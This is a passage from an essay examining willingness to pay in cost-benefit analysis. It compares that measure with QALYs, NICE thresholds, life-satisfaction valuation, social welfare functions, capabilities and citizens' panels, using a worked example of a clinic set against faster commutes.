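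Defenders of cost-benefit analysis often say that a government can share out the gains later. Davidson's deeper objection is that this is unlikely to help animals, because a bat has no use for money and governments show little sign of giving animals equal consideration when they spend it. Putting a price on bats is unnecessary if the wind farm's owners actually save as many bats elsewhere, and it does nothing for the bats that die if they don't.

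The remaining approach tries to measure the animal's own welfare. Analysts estimate how much a policy changes the length and quality of an animal's life, then multiply by a ratio representing the species' capacity for welfare relative to humans. The ratio largely determines the result. If a healthy year of human life is worth $100,000 and the best possible year for a hen counts for a hundredth as much, the hen's year is worth $1,000. At a ten-thousandth, it is worth $10. Dusel and Wieck (2025), in *Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions*, review what researchers know about including the animals' own perspective. Davidson objects that economists adopted willingness to pay precisely to avoid comparing one individual's welfare with another's. The approach does depart from standard practice, but that doesn't make it mistaken, and a doubtful ratio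 may still be closer to the truth than a ratio of zero.

According to Sunstein, American agencies tend to ignore effects on animals unless a law tells them to consider them. He would have agencies report the number of animals affected even when they can't price the harm. Readers could then judge, as with the 2024 mercury limits, whether the unpriced benefit is large enough to cover the gap between a regulation's costs and its priced benefits. If saving a dog is valued at $10,000, a regulation that costs $100 million more than its other benefits would have to save 10,000 dogs to break even.

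### Future people

People who are not yet born can't say what they would pay. Analysts can ask what people alive today would pay for the sake of later generations, but this makes those generations' interests depend on our generosity. More often, analysts predict what future people will be willing to pay and then discount it, counting a sum for less the later it arrives. At 3% a year, a $1 million loss a century from now counts as about $52,000 today, and the same loss in two centuries as about $2,700.

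One reason for discounting is that future people will probably be richer than we are, so a dollar will matter less to them. This reason doesn't apply when the harm is large enough to make them poorer. Compensating future people is also harder than compensating neighbours. We could in principle set money aside for people whom our pollution will harm, but each generation in between would have to leave it unspent.

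Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a large change in energy or transport policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two it may have changed who exists. This is a further problem for willingness to pay. Compensating variation compares a person's life with the policy to the same person's life without it, and someone who would never have been born without the policy has no such life to compare. An economist can still ask whether the people who live under one policy will be better off than the different people who would have lived under another, but that comparison does not measure anyone's willingness to pay.

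### Speaking for those who cannot

Defenders of the measure can fairly say that every procedure has this limit. Infants, hens and people born in 2150 can't vote, sit on a jury or speak at a public meeting, so someone else always has to represent them and may do it badly.

But procedures differ in what they require of the representative. A court that appoints a guardian for a child tells her to consider what is good for the child, not how much of her own money she would give up. Under willingness to pay, the weight of the child's interests depends on how much the payer cares about the child, how much money the payer has, and what else the payer wants to spend it on. An analyst can reduce this dependence by using one of the proxies, and a legislature can do so by setting minimum standards, such as a law on cage sizes that protects hens whether or not shoppers think about them.

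## Is any other measure more objective?

Officials who distrust willingness to pay can instead count years of healthy life, ask people how satisfied they are, or leave the decision to a panel of citizens. The choice of method can change the result. Suppose a city can afford only one of two programmes that cost the same. Programme A shortens the journey to work for 1,000 high earners, who have twice the national median income and would pay $500 each for it. Programme B opens a clinic for 1,000 low earners, who have half the median income and would pay $200 each. Each of them would gain 0.02 years of healthy life, or about a week.

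| | A: faster journeys | B: clinic | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total payment | $500,000 | $200,000 | A |
| Healthy years gained | 0 | 20 | B |
| Payment weighted for income | $203,000 | $492,000 | B |

The last row uses HM Treasury's weights, 0.41 for the high earners and 2.46 for the low earners. All three calculations are correct, but none is conclusive. The journeys score zero in healthy years only because saving time isn't a gain in health. The weighted result depends on the elasticity, which is how quickly the marginal utility of money falls as income rises. The clinic has the higher weighted value at any elasticity above about 0.66, but at 0.5 the journeys do, because each commuter would then gain a quarter more than each patient.

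### Healthy years

A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is one year of life in perfect health. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025) gives the example of a policy that lets two people each live an extra year at 50% quality, which adds up to one QALY.

The percentages come from surveys. NICE, which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments are worth their cost, prefers a questionnaire that asks patients about their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. A formula turns the answers into one number, using the general public's judgements of how bad different states of health would be. In a time trade-off, for example, someone who would give up two of ten years in a given state of health to spend the other eight in full health values that state at 0.8. In a standard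 gamble, people say what risk of death they would accept for a cure. People give up time or safety in these surveys instead of money, but their answers are still stated preferences, as the economist Cam Donaldson pointed out in a 2011 briefing for the Office of Health Economics.

Measuring value in time is fairer than measuring it in money in one respect, because a millionaire does not have ten times as many years to trade as a poor person. But adding up QALYs still involves value judgements. It treats a healthy year as equally valuable whoever gets it, and gives less value to saving people with lasting disabilities. If the public rates life with some disability at 0.7, giving ten more years of life to a person who has it produces 7 QALYs, while giving ten more years to someone in full health produces 10. The disabled person might rate their own life much higher than the public does.

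Donaldson prefers willingness to pay, partly because it lets people consider anything they care about, such as a clinic's location, and not only their health. He also argues that QALYs have the same distributional problem, since one patient's gain can outweigh another's loss. He is right that a total of QALYs can hide who loses. But the main complaint about adding up payments is that it gives a patient's gain more weight because she is rich, and adding up QALYs does not do that.

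The number of QALYs can also change when patients' health does not. By August 2026 NICE had adopted a new set of public valuations. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, a post for the drug industry's trade association, warns that the change could restrict access to medicines that improve life without extending it. Cross, Claxton and Hill, in *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals*, a BMJ analysis from July 2026, write that it will make the benefits of new medicines look larger than before. Both claims could be true of different medicines.

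### The price of a healthy year

QALYs can show that one treatment does more good than another, but not whether either is worth its cost. NICE judges that with a threshold, the most it will normally accept as the cost of one QALY. The standard range was £20,000 to £30,000 for more than 20 years and rose to £25,000 to £35,000 in April 2026. NICE expects to recommend three to five more medicines a year as a result, on top of about 70. The range for treatments of ultra-rare diseases is £100,000 to £300,000.

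The new range came from a trade deal with the United States, announced in December 2025, which removed American tariffs on British drug exports. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026), in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, object that a threshold should measure the health that other patients lose when the NHS pays for a new drug, not anyone's willingness to pay. They cite estimates that the NHS can produce an extra QALY for about £13,000. If so, each QALY gained from a drug at £30,000 per QALY uses money that could have produced 2.3 QALYs elsewhere. OHE's *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold* argues instead that the threshold should reflect society's priorities, including innovation and economic growth, so elected ministers should arguably control it.

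Vallejo-Torres and colleagues seem to be right that, if the budget is fixed and the aim is health, people's willingness to pay £30,000 for a healthy year does not make the drug a better use of the money than cancer screening. Willingness to pay is more relevant to how large the budget should be, and British officials have a separate figure for valuing health against other goods. In 2024 the health department valued the health benefits of raising the legal age for buying tobacco at £417 million, using £70,000 per QALY, a figure that comes from surveys of what people would pay. According to *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment*, the department has also used £15,000 per QALY, based on what it costs the NHS to produce one. At that rate, the same improvement in health would be worth £89 million. The two figures measure different things,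 so both could be accurate. If they are, and extra spending would be as productive as current spending, people would be better off with a larger health budget.

Estimates of what the NHS can produce are also disputed. Cross and colleagues used them to calculate that the trade deal, which also commits the NHS to spending much more on new medicines, would cause 229,000 excess deaths by 2036. *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* replies that the calculation is at least as uncertain as the contested estimate it relies on and leaves out the deal's benefits. Better evidence could settle much of that argument, but not the question of whether a health threshold should help to pay for industrial policy.

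Using one price for every QALY also changes the ranking in the city's case. The clinic's patients would pay $200 for 0.02 healthy years, or $10,000 per healthy year. If officials used a national average of $50,000 instead, the clinic would be worth $1 million, twice as much as the journeys. The average works like a distributional weight, even if officials don't call it one.

### Reported life satisfaction

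Another approach is to ask people how their lives are going. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) uses the question "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", which people answer on a scale from 0 to 10. Analysts then look for statistical relationships between the answers and people's circumstances, rather than asking people what made them satisfied. In one British study, unemployment was associated with a fall of 0.46 points, on top of the effect of losing a wage.

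The answers reflect what it is like to live with something, so they avoid mistaken forecasts like Wilson's about her house in Aspen. But using them to choose policies assumes that a person's life goes well to the extent that they are satisfied with it. The widows in India who rated their health too highly are a reason to doubt that. Using the answers this way also assumes that one person's 7 means the same as another's, and that a rise from 3 to 4 is worth no more than a rise from 7 to 8.

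The Treasury values one point of satisfaction for one person for one year at £13,000 in 2019 prices. This is the midpoint of two estimates, rounded to £10,000 and £16,000, and both depend on willingness to pay. The lower one starts from the value of a QALY. People with no health problems have an average score of about 8, and the guidance assumes that a score of 1 is as bad as being dead, so one QALY equals seven points:

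£70,158 ÷ (8 − 1) = £10,023

The score of 1 is partly guesswork. A small British survey put the point at which people are indifferent between living and dying at about 2, which would raise the result to £11,693.

The higher estimate comes from the relationship between satisfaction and income. If satisfaction rises by 1.96 points for each unit of the logarithm of income, someone with average earnings would give up income at this rate for a small improvement:

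£30,673 ÷ 1.96 = £15,649 per point

By the same formula, someone who earns half as much would give up half as much per point. The Treasury tells officials to use the average for everyone, for reasons of equity. That is a moral decision, and probably a good one, but it doesn't follow from the survey answers.

By the Treasury's conversion, the clinic would raise each patient's satisfaction by 0.14 points for a year, which is about 30% of the size of the effect of a year's unemployment. To match the clinic, the faster journeys would have to raise each commuter's satisfaction by the same amount. That seems unlikely for something a high earner values at $500.

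The guidance is still part of British policy. Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records that in June an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update the guidance. She replied that the Green Book published in February reaffirmed the importance of considering wellbeing.

### Social welfare functions

Matthew Adler, who defended cost-benefit analysis with Posner in 1999, later argued for a method that deals with welfare more directly. An analyst estimates how well off each person would be under each policy, then uses a formula called a social welfare function to combine these estimates. The analyst counts costs as losses of welfare, so doesn't have to put a price on a year of healthy life.

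The simplest formula adds up everyone's welfare. Adler prefers one in which the same gain in welfare counts for more if it goes to someone with a worse life. This is in addition to the fact that money does less for the rich. Suppose the city's commuters are at 80 on a scale of welfare, the patients are at 40, and the marginal utility of money falls slowly, with an elasticity of 0.5. Programme A would then raise each commuter's welfare by 0.20, and Programme B would raise each patient's by 0.16.

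| | A: faster journeys | B: clinic | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in the sum of welfare | 200 | 160 | A |
| Increase in the sum of its square roots | 11.2 | 12.6 | B |

Using square roots gives the patients enough priority to reverse the order, but a formula closer to the simple sum might not. The city cannot determine by measurement which formula is right, because the choice depends on how much more a gain matters when it goes to someone worse off.

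The method also has to compare different people's welfare, and Robbins thought such comparisons had no scientific basis. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if individuals and society both follow the standard rules for choosing under risk, and society prefers whatever everyone prefers, society must rank policies by a weighted sum of people's utilities. His theorem does not determine how to scale one person's utility against another's. In practice, analysts may have to work out people's gains from what they would pay. The 0.20 in the table, for example, comes from the commuters' $500.

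*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) offers a way to avoid comparing how strongly people feel by looking at the median gain in money as well as the mean. Cleaning the shared well would leave the three households with net gains of −$50, −$20 and $120. The project passes on the mean, which is about $17, but fails on the median, which is −$20. Using the median protects the two reluctant households, but it ignores how much anyone loses, so a policy that gave 51 people a dollar each and caused 49 others to lose their homes would pass.

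### Capabilities

Sen and Nussbaum judge policies by people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, play and control over one's environment, and argues that a government should bring everyone up to a minimum level of each. Sen has declined to draw up a fixed list and would leave the choice of capabilities to public discussion.

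If the low earners lack adequate health care, Nussbaum's approach favours the clinic, regardless of what anyone would pay for either programme. If both groups are above every minimum, the list doesn't determine which programme to choose. Somebody has to decide what goes on the list and how high each minimum should be, and critics object that philosophers shouldn't tell other people what a good life contains. Nussbaum can reply that the list guarantees opportunities, which people are free not to use.

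Another problem is that turning capabilities into one number implies a rate of exchange between them. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which Sen helped to develop, combines life expectancy, schooling and income, so it implicitly values a year of life in terms of income. The economist Martin Ravallion pointed out in 2012 that a revised version of the index valued an extra year of life much less in poor countries than in rich ones. Simply adding up what people would pay has the same fault, because poor people can pay less for an extra year of life.

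Anand, drawing on Sen's work, argues that public decisions should also take account of rights, promises and fair procedures. Some retired people in Britain paid taxes for 40 years believing that the state would look after them "from cradle to grave", and now have to pay for residential care. Their complaint is that the state broke a promise, which is different from saying that care would benefit them. Anand suggests scoring each option on everything that matters and combining the scores without converting them into money. But if cost is one of the things scored, the weights still imply a monetary value for each of the others.

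### Citizens' panels

Sagoff's distinction between consumers and citizens suggests letting people discuss a decision before making it. Organisers usually choose a few dozen people at random, adjust the selection to resemble the population, and let them question experts before they vote. NICE set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public in 2002. In 2008 most of its members wanted NICE to consider how severe a disease is. Since 2022 NICE has counted QALYs for the most severely ill patients at up to 1.7 times the normal value, a change that Vallejo-Torres and colleagues say followed deliberation with the public.

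A panel could ask about things that can't be learned from payments, such as why the low earners have no clinic and whether the commuters could travel at a quieter time. Each member has one vote regardless of wealth, but equal votes are also a value judgement, because a member with a mild preference counts as much as one whose health is at stake. The result may depend on which experts the organisers invite and which members talk most. Running several panels on the same question would show how much these factors affect the result, but that is too slow and expensive for most government decisions.

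A panel also has to decide how much to spend. If it recommends opening the clinic as long as the cost is no more than $300,000, it has stated a willingness to pay on the city's behalf. Unlike the patients' $200 each, that figure doesn't depend on how much money the patients have.

### What an objective standard would be

An official can often apply these methods without adding her own opinion once someone has chosen the questionnaire, the formula or the list. In that sense, willingness to pay is as objective as most of them and more objective than some, since a payment is easier to record than a capability. But its critics often want a standard that does not depend on anyone's preferences.

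Philosophers disagree about whether any such standard exists. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or it is holy because they love it. We can similarly ask whether people want the clinic because it is good, or whether their wanting it is what makes it good.

On some theories, a thing's value depends on people's attitudes. David Lewis argued in 1989 that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which include imagining as fully as possible what it would be like. On this kind of theory, people can be wrong about what is valuable, since those who have never had clean water, for example, may not be able to imagine the difference it would make. But the theory also implies that nothing is good unless someone would care about it under some conditions.

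G. E. Moore thought some things were good in that way. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he imagined two worlds that nobody could ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth, and thought it would still be better for the beautiful one to exist. Many people find that hard to believe about scenery, but the idea is more plausible when applied to people's lives. Someone who has grown up in slavery and has never wanted anything else still seems to be missing something good.

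Even if value depends on attitudes, measuring it by what people would pay requires a further argument, such as that money is a convenient measure or that each person will bear the cost of her own choice. Suppose the clinic's patients inherit enough to match the commuters' incomes. They might now offer $800 each instead of $200, although they dislike being ill as much as before. Someone who thinks attitudes determine value has no reason to say the clinic has become four times as valuable. She could instead measure attitudes by votes, by the hours people would give up, or by how they would feel with full information.

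If some things are good regardless of what anyone wants, payments can at most be evidence of which things those are, though they may sometimes be good evidence. In 1906 Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of the weight of an ox at a livestock show, and the median was only nine pounds above the true figure of 1,198. The crowd did well because many people in it knew about cattle and their errors largely cancelled out. People who have used a clinic may be just as well placed to judge it, but few people know enough to judge the value of a remote species or a very small risk. Adding up payments also gives rich people's judgments more weight, roughly as if Galton had counted rich visitors' guesses several times, which would not have improved his estimate.

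People who believe in objective value still have to explain how an official could find out what is valuable. They can argue for a list of goods and test it against people's experience, but others may argue just as sincerely for a different list. An official who follows such a list has to rely on somebody's judgement about what is good for the patients, while an official who records their $200 does not.
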